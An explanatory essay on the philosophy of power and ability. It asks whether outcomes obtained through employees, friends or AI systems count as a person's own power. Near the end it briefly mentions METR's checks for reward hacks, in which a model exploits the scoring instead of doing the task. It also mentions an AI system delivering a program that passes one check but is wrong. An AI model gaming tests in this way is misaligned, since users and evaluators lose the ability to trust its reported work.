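# Power-to, power-over and outcomes achieved through others

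## Two senses of power, and the problem of outcomes obtained through others

Philosophers and political scientists use "power" in two main senses. Power-to is a capacity to bring something about, such as a person's power to lift a crate or sell her house. Power-over is a hold that one person has over another, such as an officer's power over a private. However, people can get much of what they want only because somebody else will do what they ask, and it is not obvious how much of the power in such cases belongs to the person asking.

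Mara cannot program, and she needs a payroll program by Friday. She can order an employee to write it, ask a friend who writes software and would be happy to help, or instruct an AI system to write it. Or she may ask nobody, and a relative who has heard about her trouble writes it anyway. In each case, she has the same program by Friday. Many people would say that the power to get the program is Mara's when she orders the employee but not when the relative steps in unasked, and would hesitate over the friend and the AI system. It is hard to find a definition of power that gives those answers.

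Power-to is an agent's capacity to bring about an outcome. Power-over is an agent's capacity to get another agent to do, or undergo, something. Power-with is the capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of others. *On the Concept of Power* (Parietti 2015) traces this last phrase to a 1925 paper by Mary Follett. Mara is the requester, the person whose power is in question, even in the version where she requests nothing. The helper is the other agent, human or AI, whose conduct produces the program. When Mara gives her employee orders, she has power-over the employee and perhaps, through it, the power to get the program. When the relative steps in, Mara exercises no power over anybody, but she still gets the program.

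### From Hobbes to Morriss

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave classic statements of both ideas. In Part I of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Others are instrumental, such as riches, reputation, friends and even good luck, and help a person to acquire more. Having servants or friends is power, he writes, "for they are strengths united". He holds that the greatest human power combines the powers of most people, united by consent in a single person who can use them at will.

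On this definition, Mara's employee and her friend are as clearly part of her power as her own wits are. The relative may be too. Hobbes counts any quality that makes a person loved by many as power, because it brings their help, and he does not require her to ask for it.

Eleven years earlier, in the *Elements of Law*, he had given an account that sounds quite different: one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, so power is simply the excess of the one over the other, and equal powers destroy each other. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) treats the *Leviathan* passage as a source of the tradition that understands power as a relation between an agent and outcomes, and the *Elements* passage as an expression of the rival tradition, which understands it as a relation between agents. An example from *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (Field 2014) shows what the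 idea of excess adds: in a race for an apple, the slower runner may be quite fast, but his speed gets him nothing.

The subtraction does little to determine Mara's power. Nobody is trying to stop her from having a payroll program, so there is nothing to subtract, and the formula doesn't specify whether her initial power is her own skill or her skill together with her friend's. Field also notes that the powers of two friends add up, whereas powers cancel in the formula, so friendship does not fit a definition of power as excess.

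Field argues that Hobbes changed his mind about this. In his early works, she says, a person's power consists of her faculties of body and mind, and friends or riches are at most signs of those faculties or channels for them. He wrote in *De Cive* (1642) that associating with others gives a man no more reason to glory in himself, because he is worth only what he can do without relying on anyone else. In *Leviathan*, he judges power by what it achieves rather than by where it comes from. Riches are power if their owner is generous with them, because generosity wins friends and servants; otherwise they only attract envy. The sciences are a small power, because few people recognise them.

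Field acknowledges that many commentators think the early works already treat friends and riches as powers proper. That reading has some textual support, since the *Elements* lists friendship and favour among the "farther powers" that people acquire. Her case rests on how Hobbes goes on to use the list. When he argues that people are roughly equal in power, for instance, he compares their strength, wit and knowledge but never asks whether they have equally helpful friends, which seems a strong point in her favour. She also doubts that "power" in the *Elements* usually means the excess at all, because Hobbes speaks there of people with equal power, who would have none under the formula. If she is right, the deeper disagreement between the two books is over whether other people's help counts as power. Mara would then have no power to get a payroll program by the early standard, but several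 by the later one.

The German sociologist Max Weber included resistance in his definition of power. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defines power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Anter's *Power and Rulership in Max Weber* quotes a newer translation, "even against resistance", which is closer to the "auch gegen Widerstreben" of the German edition, *Grundriss der Sozialökonomik, III. Abteilung, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (1921).

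"Despite resistance" suggests that power exists only where somebody resists, while "even against resistance" also covers cases where nobody does. The second phrase suggests testing whether Mara would still get her way if the helper were unwilling. An unwilling employee would probably still write the program, grudgingly, to keep the job, but an unwilling friend would not. So on a strict reading, Mara has power in the employee's case and is only lucky in the friend's. Abizadeh thinks the strict reading rests on a mistake. Some social relations consist of resistance and others of assistance, and he sees no reason why only a capacity to overcome resistance should count as social power.

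Weber defines power as a probability, so it comes in degrees. Anter points out that this makes power measurable in principle, on a scale from power to powerlessness. If Mara's employee would deliver by Friday nine times out of ten and her friend six times out of ten, then whether the power is hers is at least partly a question of how much she has in each case.

Robert Dahl's later definition made power-over central to American political science, but in 1972 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin returned to the ordinary meaning of the word. She relates "power" to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, to be able, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes her conclusion that power is "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal". Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (2013) reproduces a passage in which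 she sharply distinguishes power over others, which is relational, from the power to accomplish something by oneself, which "is not relational at all". The second kind may still involve other people if the thing a person can do is itself social.

Mara's case fits neither description. She cannot get the program by herself, but a payroll program is not a social achievement in the way that winning an election is, where other people are part of the result. In her case other people are part of the means, which the contrast between "relational" and "by himself" does not obviously cover.

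Peter Morriss, whose account of power as an ability is the starting point for many later writers, defines power as a capacity "to effect outcomes", that is, to bring about states of affairs. The definition does not specify how. A person who bakes a loaf and a person who sends out for one both end up with bread, and the word "effect" does not settle which of them has effected that outcome. (Whether power-over is a kind of power-to is a separate dispute. Parietti says it is, Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, treats the two as aspects of one concept of social power, and Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, replies that people's dependence on one another leaves the concept of ability unchanged.) Parietti complains that nearly all such definitions are circular, because they explain power by what a person "can" do, and "can" just means "has the power to". The complaint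 is fair but limited. It shows that Mara's case depends on what it takes for "Mara can get a payroll program by Friday" to be true.

### Ability, disposition and compliance

In everyday terms, an ability is something a person can do if she tries. Theories of ability differ over how to make that exact, but they share the idea that people keep their abilities when they aren't using them. For example, a sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano.

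In this respect abilities resemble dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is fragile because it tends to break when struck, and it is fragile even while it sits safely in a cupboard. Steven Lukes, who had earlier defended a view of power as something exercised over people, later treated power as dispositional too, calling it "a potentiality that may never be actualized" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). So if Mara has the power to get the program, she has it on Monday, and she keeps it even if she then decides to work out the wages by hand.

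Compliance means that the helper does what the requester asks, whatever the motive. Weber's notion of obedience is similar. For Weber, a person obeys when the content of a command becomes the basis of his action, regardless of what he thinks of it. When classifying kinds of authority, Weber disregards whether the person submits or sympathetically agrees. He adds that an employer has authority over a worker even though the worker entered the contract freely. Compliance is somewhat wider than obedience because it also covers the friend, who is under no command. It covers an AI system that follows an instruction, whether or not the system has motives. It doesn't cover the relative, because Mara made no request.

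Mara's situation is odd because a helper's tendency to comply is itself a disposition. The glass breaks when struck because of how it is made. Similarly, when Mara asks for her program, she gets it largely because of how the helper is made.

One way to handle this is to ask how Mara's prospects change with the wishes of the people around her. *Power and Luck* (2012) gives a definition of this type, from the political scientist Keith Dowding. An actor's power is the probability that she gets what she wants if she acts, across all the possible worlds that match the actual one except in other people's preferences. Her luck and her decisiveness (the difference that trying makes to her chance of success) depend on what others happen to want, but her power does not.

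Suppose Mara's friend is in the mood to write software this week. Mara's chances of getting the software are excellent in the actual world, but only moderate across the whole range of worlds, which includes those in which the friend is busy, bored or cross with her. On Dowding's definition, the moderate figure is her power and the rest is luck. Hobbes listed good luck among the instrumental powers, so he would not have subtracted it. Mara's chances drop less with an employee, because the wage and the contract stay in place while the employee's inclinations vary.

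The AI system is harder to classify. If its readiness to follow instructions is a preference, we must vary it under Dowding's formula, and Mara's power includes only what she could still achieve when the system prefers not to follow them. If its readiness is more like the working of a car engine, we hold it fixed, and her power includes everything the system helps her achieve. The formula doesn't settle which treatment is right, and most of her power could depend on the choice.

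### What she can bring about and what she gets credit for

Questions about power are easily confused with questions about credit. If we ask on Monday whether Mara can get a payroll program by Friday, we are asking about her power, and the question has an answer whether or not she ever tries. Once the program is running on Saturday, we can also ask whether it is her own accomplishment. This is a question about credit, the judgement that an outcome which has occurred is a person's own doing, so it arises only after there is an outcome to judge.

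Whether Mara had the power to get the program and whether she deserves credit for it can have different answers. If she could have had it just by asking but never asked, she had the power, but there is nothing to credit her with. If she orders her employee to write it, she may well have had the power, but the employee gets the credit for the code, while Mara gets some for paying everyone on time. If she knows nothing about programming and pastes together fragments from the internet until something happens to run, nobody would have said beforehand that she could do it, yet she put the program together herself.

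In an early remark about glorying, Hobbes holds that what a person does with others' help adds neither to her power nor to her grounds for pride. This implies that an employer with fifty programmers has no more power to obtain a program than someone with no help, which is hard to believe. People may hesitate to say that Mara has the power to produce software through an AI system partly because they are reluctant to praise her for it. But one can consistently hold that she has the power and deserves little of the credit.

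### Why the answer matters when AI systems do the work

Mistakes in attributing power were less serious when all helpers were human. If an observer left the employee's skill out of Mara's power, it still counted as the employee's, so a total of what humans could do would include it. When the helper is an AI system, there is no second human to credit, so its contribution is either counted as human power or left out of the human total.

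Two hypothetical towns each have a hundred residents. In the first, thirty residents can write a payroll program and there are no AI systems. In the second, only five can, but an AI system will write one for anybody who asks. A measure that counts the system's compliance as the residents' power gives the first town thirty and the second a hundred. A measure that leaves compliance out gives them thirty and five, which reverses the ranking. If the company that runs the system switches it off, the second town's score on the first measure falls from a hundred to five, even though its residents' own skills have not changed.

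Researchers have begun to formulate such measures as goals for AI systems. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) counts, roughly, how many goals a person can freely choose to reach given her information, her cognitive capabilities and "others' behavior". In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the basic quantity is a discounted probability that the person attains a given goal, which depends partly on the AI system's own policy (its rule for choosing actions). *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares such measures with empowerment, an older measure of the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about later states of the world.

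If a measure includes the system's own conduct, a more helpful system can raise the human's score without changing the human. An AI system built to raise such a score could teach Mara to program, or it could become very good at writing payroll programs for her. Teaching her would fit the 2025 paper's goals for its robot, which include sharing information and improving human cognition. A measure that ignored the system's compliance would reward only the teaching.

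## Whether another agent's compliance can be part of a person's ability

On the simplest theory of ability, which philosophers call the conditional analysis, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) traces the theory to G. E. Moore's *Ethics* of 1912, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds something close to it in David Hume. It gives the right answer for most of the things people can and cannot do. It also seems to imply that Mara can get her program, because if she tried to get one by Friday, she would ask her friend and the friend would write it.

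The formula does not require the person who tries to be the one who does the work. People try to get a taxi by raising an arm, or to get a leak mended by ringing a plumber, and somebody else does the rest.

Some of the reluctance to say that Mara has the ability comes from the verb "write". She would fail if she tried to write a payroll program, so she cannot write one, as the conditional analysis implies. She can only get one written. But power-to concerns outcomes, and the outcome here is that she has a working program by Friday, whoever writes it.

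If anything, the conditional analysis counts too much help towards a person's ability. When the relative is already writing the program unasked, Mara meets the condition because she would have one by Friday if she tried to get one, even though she would also have one if she didn't try. The analysis doesn't require that her trying make a difference.

### Missed putts, red sweets and a forgetful friend

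The philosopher J. L. Austin's famous 1956 example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt seems to show that the conditional analysis demands too much. The golfer tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed the ball if he had tried, but surely he was able to hole it. Similarly, suppose Mara's friend, who has always been dependable, agrees on Monday to write the program and then forgets. Mara tried and got nothing, so by the analysis she was unable to get a program that week. It seems more natural to say that she was able to get one and that this time her attempt failed.

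Defenders of the analysis often reply by distinguishing general from specific ability. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, she has the specific ability as well. On this defence, the conditional analysis describes only specific ability, which the golfer lacked at that moment even though he kept the general one. Vetter and Jaster point out that if someone reaches for a coin and it slips through her fingers, the defender must say that she was unable to pick it up in that situation, and must say the same about every other failed attempt.

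The distinction between general and specific ability is still useful for thinking about help. Mara may have a general ability to get software written, because somebody she knows will usually write it for her, yet lack the specific ability this week because everyone she could ask is on holiday. Somebody who usually has no programmer to ask may have the specific ability for a few days while a cousin who writes software is visiting.

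Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample suggests that the conditional analysis also demands too little. He imagines that he is offered a bowl of sweets and has a pathological aversion to the red ones, so he cannot touch them. He would have taken a red sweet if he had chosen to, because he could only have made that choice without the aversion. The conditional is therefore true, but he is unable to take a red sweet.

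Mara could have a similar difficulty with favours. Her friend would start writing the program as soon as she asked, but she dreads being in anyone's debt so much that she cannot ask. The conditional analysis still implies that she can get the program. This looks wrong, and it shows that a helper's readiness to comply is never enough. The requester must also be able to ask, which in this case depends on Mara rather than her friend.

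Donald Davidson concluded that the "if" clause must not contain a verb of action, or any other verb for which it makes sense to ask whether the person can do it. "Ask" is such a verb. Davidson proposed replacing it with suitable beliefs and desires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a man with Lehrer's aversion cannot form the desire either.

Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan propose a different repair, on which a person can do X if there is some "practically available" action such that she would do X if she tried to do that action. This handles requests, because asking the friend is such an action. But the theory doesn't explain what makes an action practically available. Mara cannot program, but if she tried to type the characters of a payroll program in the right order, she would produce the program herself. Typing that sequence should not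 count as practically available to her, whereas sending the friend a message should. Explaining this difference, however, requires the idea of what she is able to do, which the theory was supposed to explain.

### Abilities as dispositions

Conditional accounts of dispositions have similar problems. Such an account might define a fragile glass as one that would break when struck, but a fragile glass stuffed with styrofoam would survive a blow. Philosophers say that the packing masks the fragility. Other dispositions are "finkish", meaning that they vanish as soon as they are tested. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity to anyone who touches it, but a safety device may cut the current at the first touch, so nobody gets a shock.

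Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Fara and a few others suggested that if conditionals fail for dispositions in much the same way as they fail for abilities, then perhaps abilities are dispositions, and the fault lies in the conditionals. On Fara's account, a person has the ability to do X in circumstances C if and only if she is disposed to do X when she tries to in C. Vihvelin says that an ability is a disposition or a bundle of dispositions. This position, the new dispositionalism, deals well with the golfer. It also deals well with the gymnast who cannot do a handstand on a rocking boat, since the boat only masks her ability.

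A helper's disposition to comply can also be masked or finkish. If Mara's friend is willing to help but stuck until Saturday somewhere without a phone signal, her power seems to be intact but obstructed. A different friend might feel generous towards everybody until someone asks for a favour, and then lose that feeling. By the standard that applies to the live wire, this friend is disposed to help. But Mara will never get a program out of such a friend, and it would be odd to say that she has the power to get one. So a helper's disposition to comply does not automatically give the requester a power.

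Randolph Clarke made a related objection to the new dispositionalism in 2009. Suppose something would stop a person from acting if she tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to her. Clarke grants that she may keep the general capacity, but he says that it isn't up to her whether she exercises it, and that in an ordinary sense she is unable to act. A new dispositionalist can answer that she lacks only the specific ability, and that the theory concerns the general one.

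The answer may be good enough for handstands, but it is less satisfying when a helper is involved, because so little of a helper's readiness is up to the requester. The company that supplies Mara's AI system can close her account on Wednesday. On this answer, she would still have a general capacity to get programs, currently masked, but that capacity would not help her pay anyone.

The theory also has trouble with people who cannot try. Peter van Inwagen's example is Betty, who is in a coma and cannot raise her arm, although she would raise it if she tried. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to react to conditions it cannot be in. He says that a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Clarke finds this hard to accept, because a ball's bounciness should depend on the rubber, not the nail.

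Vihvelin's subtler reply is that if the coma leaves intact the mechanism that turns Betty's attempts into movements, then in one sense she is able to raise her arm and merely unable to try. In another sense she is unable to raise it, because she lacks other dispositions in the bundle, such as the disposition to form intentions in response to her desires. Vetter and Jaster think this only moves the problem. A coma could leave those further mechanisms intact too and simply deprive them of anything to work on, since something can keep a disposition forever without meeting the conditions that trigger it. But they argue that, in one important sense of "ability", a person who has an ability must be able to start exercising it. This seems right, and it applies to the Mara who cannot bring herself to ask, because she has no way to start even if her friend is ready and her voice works.

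None of these writers was considering abilities that depend on a helper. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter describes the new dispositionalism as primarily a theory of free will, which aims to show that people could have acted otherwise even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. Its usual examples are therefore simple acts such as raising an arm, in which nobody else takes part. But Fara's formula allows for circumstances, and these could include having an obliging programmer at hand.

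### Success in enough situations

Romy Jaster's success view, from 2020, replaces the conditional with a proportion. In simplified form, a person has the ability to do X if and only if she does X in a sufficiently high share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to:

(relevant situations in which she intends to do X and does it) ÷ (relevant situations in which she intends to do X) ≥ some threshold

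If the golfer holes 95 out of 100 such putts, one miss doesn't show a lack of ability. If Mara would have her program by Friday in 85 out of 100 relevant situations, she has the ability at a threshold of 80% but not at 90%. The formula counts only whether she gets what she intends, so the friend's compliance can raise her score as much as her own skill would.

Her score depends heavily on which situations we count as relevant. It will be high if we hold her circle of friends fixed and vary only their moods and schedules, but it will fall if we include situations in which she has just moved to a town where she knows nobody. Keith Dowding's definition of power, which varied only other people's preferences, required a similar choice. John Greco's version of the success idea makes the choice explicit by defining an ability relative to an environment. A person has the ability if they have a high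 rate of success across the nearby possible worlds in which they are in that environment. On this definition, Mara can have the ability relative to an office with an AI system and lack it relative to a cabin without one.

Whether Mara is able to get a payroll program depends on how often she gets one when she means to. Gilbert Ryle says that part of having an ability is doing the thing well whenever one does it at all. This condition leaves out intentions, and Vetter and Jaster show that it is not sufficient for having an ability. If the sprinter Usain Bolt ever ran 100 metres in five seconds, he would have done so successfully, so by this condition alone he would count as able to do it. Mara would meet the condition too, because whenever she gets a payroll program she succeeds in getting one.

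A requester may have only limited control over what a helper produces. Anthony Kenny pointed out that a person with a pack of cards can pick out, on request, a card that is either black or red, but cannot pick out a red card on request, or a black one. Helpers who use their own judgement often put requesters in this position. If Mara's friend will write either a spreadsheet or a web page, depending on his mood, then Mara can get a payroll program, but she can get neither a spreadsheet nor a web page on request. How much she can do through him therefore depends on how exactly we describe the outcome, and if the description is exact enough, she may be able to do very little.

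One success account does exclude the friend, because Ernest Sosa (2007) defines a competence as a disposition "with a basis resident in the competent agent". Sosa is concerned with knowledge, though, and success through one's own competence matters more for credit than for power. Without a clause like Sosa's, none of these theories excludes a helper.

### Mara and her duplicate

The basis of a disposition is roughly whatever about a thing gives it the disposition. A fragile glass has its molecular structure as a basis, while much of the basis of Mara's power to get a program seems to be in her friend's mind. *Unfinkable dispositions* describes a causal basis, as philosophers traditionally understand it, as a property that is "not necessarily intrinsic", meaning that it may depend on things outside the object that has it. Whether compliance can be part of an ability depends on whether the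 basis of an ability can also depend on things outside the person.

Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities provides a test. A person's narrow abilities depend only on her internal constitution, so any exact duplicate of her under the same laws of nature has them too. Her wide abilities also depend on her surroundings. An exact duplicate of Mara living in a valley with no programmers and no AI system would have the same narrow abilities as Mara. She could explain what a payroll has to include, type at the same speed, and write an equally charming request. But she would get nothing by sending that request to her neighbours, because none of them can program.

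If an ability must have its basis inside the person, neither woman has the ability to get a payroll program, and Mara has only an opportunity that her duplicate lacks.

There is some support for this view. Philosophers of dispositions discuss a concrete block attached to an explosive that will go off if anything hits the block. The block would break if struck, but it isn't fragile, because the explosive would break it rather than anything about the concrete. A person who cannot program but sits beside a machine that can seems similar. It would also be strange if Mara gained an ability just because a company elsewhere had finished training a model, since we usually expect people's abilities to stay with them when their surroundings change.

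But if power must have its basis inside the person, hardly anybody has the kind of power that social scientists study. Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, gives the example of a boss who can fire an employee. She has this power only because other people will act on her decision. HR will stop his pay, security will keep him out of the building and IT will close his account. A duplicate of the boss who is alone on an island cannot fire anybody, so on this view the boss has no more power than her duplicate, and the same is true of a judge or a prime minister.

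A defender of the narrow view might reply that bosses have only an ability to give instructions, plus a great deal of opportunity. This reply is coherent on Fara's account, which specifies abilities relative to circumstances. Mara and her duplicate both have the ability to get a program in circumstances where an obliging programmer is available, but only Mara is in those circumstances. This description keeps all the facts but counts the friend as part of Mara's opportunity rather than her ability.

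The problem is that this leaves rather little to count as a person's ability. Almost anyone, including a child of eight, can get things when surrounded by people who will provide them on request. People still differ somewhat, because it takes some knowledge to describe a payroll properly and to notice when the program has deducted the wrong tax. Any theory would count these skills as Mara's own, but we can infer very little from them about whether her staff will be paid on Friday.

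### Keys, cities and friends

In 2003 Jennifer McKitrick argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, so that two exact duplicates can differ in them. In one of her examples, a key loses its power to open a particular door when a locksmith changes the lock, though the key itself has not changed. Similarly, a city may become vulnerable, without any change inside the city, when someone switches off a defence system stationed outside it. Vetter and Jaster accept that such exceptions exist but still regard intrinsic dispositions as the standard case.

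In her book *Potentiality*, Vetter explains how an extrinsic disposition of this kind could arise. She thinks that several things can have a potentiality jointly. The key by itself has the potentiality to open locks of a certain shape, and the door by itself has the potentiality to be opened by keys of a certain shape. They also have a joint potentiality for the key to open the door. According to the *Vetter Ch4 handout* from Metaphysics of Entanglement, an Oxford research project, she holds that joint potentialities give rise to extrinsic ones. The key therefore has an extrinsic potentiality to open this particular door.

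The account extends easily to Mara. She can ask for and describe a program, and her friend is able and willing to write it for her. Together they have the potentiality to produce a payroll program by Friday, which gives Mara an extrinsic potentiality to get one. Her duplicate has no such partner and so lacks this potentiality. On this view, the friend's compliance is part of what Mara's ability consists in, just as the shape of the lock is part of what the key's power consists in.

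The account also suggests that if an ability depends on something outside the person, we should keep that thing in place when we test her. To find out whether a key opens the front door, for example, we try it in that door's lock. This conflicts with Dowding's rule, which would vary the friend's willingness because it is a preference.

However, joint potentialities may be too easy to have. Vetter allows a potentiality to be very slight, so anything that can break at all has some potentiality to break. The Metaphysics of Entanglement handout adds that she gives no sufficient conditions for having a joint potentiality, and no necessary ones beyond the trivial one that the things exist. Mara presumably has some slight joint potentiality with any programmer who might one day decide to help her. If so, having an extrinsic potentiality to get a program is unremarkable, and we need to know how strong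 it is.

The account is also symmetrical. The reasoning that gives Mara an extrinsic potentiality to get a program through her friend also gives the friend one to supply a program to Mara. David Lewis notes in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that two things can each be disposed to respond to the other and produce the response jointly. The account describes what the pair can do without identifying whose power it is.

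We could say the power belongs to whoever can decide the matter. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert says an agent has power with respect to an outcome to the extent that she can "voluntarily determine" whether it occurs, and explicitly includes outcomes she gets by moving another agent to act. By that standard, Mara and the friend both have some power, since there will be no program unless she asks and he agrees.

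The comparison with keys begins to fail here, because a friend can refuse a perfectly good request, whereas a working lock opens when the right key turns in it. Helen Steward distinguishes the two-way powers of agents, who can act or refrain even with all the prior conditions fixed, from the one-way powers of objects, which operate whenever their conditions arise. Mara's request is therefore less certain to succeed than turning a key, and how much less depends on how firmly her friend is disposed to agree. Menge would not credit a boss with power if her staff stayed late only when they felt generous. An AI system that carries out nearly every ordinary instruction is closer to the lock, although such systems also refuse some requests, and the companies that run them can change which ones.

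The extrinsic view seems better suited to power-to than the narrow view. The narrow view is useful for describing what Mara herself is like, but people who ask whether she has the power to get a program generally want to know what she can bring about in her situation. Anyone who holds the extrinsic view has to accept, though, that a helper who might comply adds much less to her power than one who reliably will.

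### Ableness, and the mistake of counting resources

Peter Morriss distinguishes a person's ability, which is what she can do in general, from her ableness, which is what she can do in her actual circumstances. Mara and her duplicate have the same abilities, but only Mara has the ableness to get a payroll program. Ableness resembles the tennis player's specific ability on the service line. With this term, we can describe Mara's situation accurately without first deciding whether the friend is "really" part of her.

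Morriss also warns against confusing a power with the thing that gives someone the power. He calls this the vehicle fallacy, after Kenny, who described alcohol as the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate. Money, weapons and office are vehicles, and so is a subscription to an AI system. Counting subscriptions to find out how many people can get a payroll program would be an example of the fallacy. Two people may have the same subscription, but only one of them may know what a payroll must contain, such as pension contributions.

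Menge draws much the same line when he says that social scientists who discuss power in terms of resources are discussing the causal bases of abilities, not the abilities themselves. A resource that works for one purpose may also be useless for another. In an example Menge borrows from David Baldwin, what a state needs to deter a nuclear attack is probably quite different from what it needs to influence another country's trade policy. Menge adds that access to a resource is itself social, because other people have to leave the resource alone and often have to keep it running. Mara's subscription, for example, is useful only while the supplier honours it.

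The vehicle fallacy is not a reason to leave helpers out of a person's power altogether. Having a friend who programs is a vehicle, but the fact that the friend would write the program if Mara asked is a large part of what makes it true that she can get one. Gilabert lists separate questions to ask about any power: who holds it, over whom or what, with which resources and under what enabling conditions. The friend can appear in the answer to several of them.

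Whether we should look for ability or ableness depends on why we are asking. Morriss distinguishes three purposes for which people ascribe power. The practical purpose is to find out what we can do ourselves, and what others could do to us or for us. The moral purpose is to settle who is responsible, since a person can often excuse herself by showing that a matter was not in her power. The evaluative purpose is to judge a society by the power its members have. The three purposes lead to different answers in Mara's case.

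When Mara makes her plans on Monday, she should take her friend and her AI system into account, according to how likely she thinks each is to comply. Where the basis of her ability lies makes no difference to the plan. A rival firm that wanted to know what she could do by Friday would also have to take them into account.

If nobody has been paid by Friday, "I can't program" is a poor excuse when she could have had the program by asking. For the purpose of assigning blame, she had the power, provided she knew, or should have known, that help was available. It is hard to blame someone for not asking if they had no idea that the person at the next desk wrote payroll software, even though a single question would have been enough. Blame therefore requires both ableness and some knowledge of it.

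The evaluative purpose is harder because we may want to know more than one thing about a society. Take the earlier town where most residents depend on an AI system for their payroll programs. We could not use a single number to measure both whether people there can get what they need and how badly they would fare without the system. We should count ableness for the first and what they can do on their own for the second.

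### How reliable the help must be

All of these accounts need some standard for how often an attempt must succeed, and ordinary speech has no fixed one. Vetter and Jaster note that Usain Bolt counts as able to run 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. An artist may count as able to produce innovative work after making only one or two such pieces in a lifetime. Kenny thought that a single performance might be enough to show that someone can push his wife across Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow on a tightrope. We expect far more frequent success for most everyday abilities, since someone who manages to start her car only one morning in ten can't rely on it to get to work.

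AI systems make the question less abstract, because researchers have measured how often these systems succeed at tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty by the time a human expert needs, not by the time the model spends working.

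In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand report, puts the 80% horizon at a little over three hours. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are better for showing how much the threshold matters than for judging what AI systems can do now.

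If an expert would need about 16 hours to write Mara's program, and her AI system performs as these figures suggest, then whether she is able to get the program depends on how likely success must be to count as an ability. She is able to get it if a 50% chance is enough, but not if she needs 80%, though she could still get a simpler program that would take an expert three hours. Even 80% is a low standard for wages, since it would leave the staff without a working payroll one time in five. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

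An average success rate can also hide how an agent does on a particular task. METR gives the example of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If Mara's program is one on which it always fails, asking again will not help, and it is misleading to say she has half an ability to get it. On Jaster's view, we would have to decide whether the relevant situations are those in which Mara wants this particular program or some program of similar difficulty. The first fits the practical purpose better, because she has to run this payroll.

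A real request will probably also go less well than a test. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work. Mara cannot program, so she may leave something important out of her instructions or miss a mistake in the result. Her own narrow abilities matter here too, since someone who knows payroll thoroughly will get more from the same system than someone who doesn't.

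Finally, these figures concern the helper's competence, not its compliance. A system could be able to write any payroll program but refuse to write this one, or accept every request but botch most of them. Roughly speaking, Mara's chance of getting her program is the chance that the helper takes on the task as she asked, multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds. If a system does what she asks nine times out of ten, and succeeds in eight out of ten of those attempts, her chance is 72%, which is below an 80% threshold even though the system's competence meets it.

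Inability and noncompliance can be hard to tell apart in practice. METR checks its test runs for "reward hacks", in which a model earns a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, and human reviewers rescore runs where necessary. Mara has no reviewers, so if her AI system gives her a program that passes the one example she tried but pays everybody else the wrong amount, she may not be able to tell whether the system couldn't do what she asked or could have but didn't.

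## Getting outcomes through power over another agent

When Mara orders her employee to write the payroll program, she gets it through her power over someone else. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl tried to define this kind of power precisely enough to measure it. His starting idea is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For example, a man on a street corner who commands all the drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends cars left or right at a junction where most traffic goes straight does have power over the drivers.

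### Dahl's measure

Dahl turns the idea into a subtraction:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does a particular thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act. M, from the German *Macht*, is the amount of A's power. In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from Dahl doesn't change that chance, it gives him no power over whether Jones reads the book. If a threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

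Here are some invented figures for Mara, where the act in question is delivering a payroll program by Friday:

| Case | p₁ (Mara asks) | p₂ (Mara does not ask) | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary employee | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| A keen employee who had already planned to write it | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| The relative who is writing it unasked | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| An employee who resents orders | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

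Dahl allows negative values like the last one. He imagines a son who would otherwise stay at home on Saturday but always goes swimming if his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn.

The example of the keen employee shows that M does not measure how well Mara will do. She is more likely to get her program from him than from the ordinary employee, yet she has much less power over him. By this measure, an employer who hires enthusiastic people and trains them to see what needs doing steadily loses power over them.

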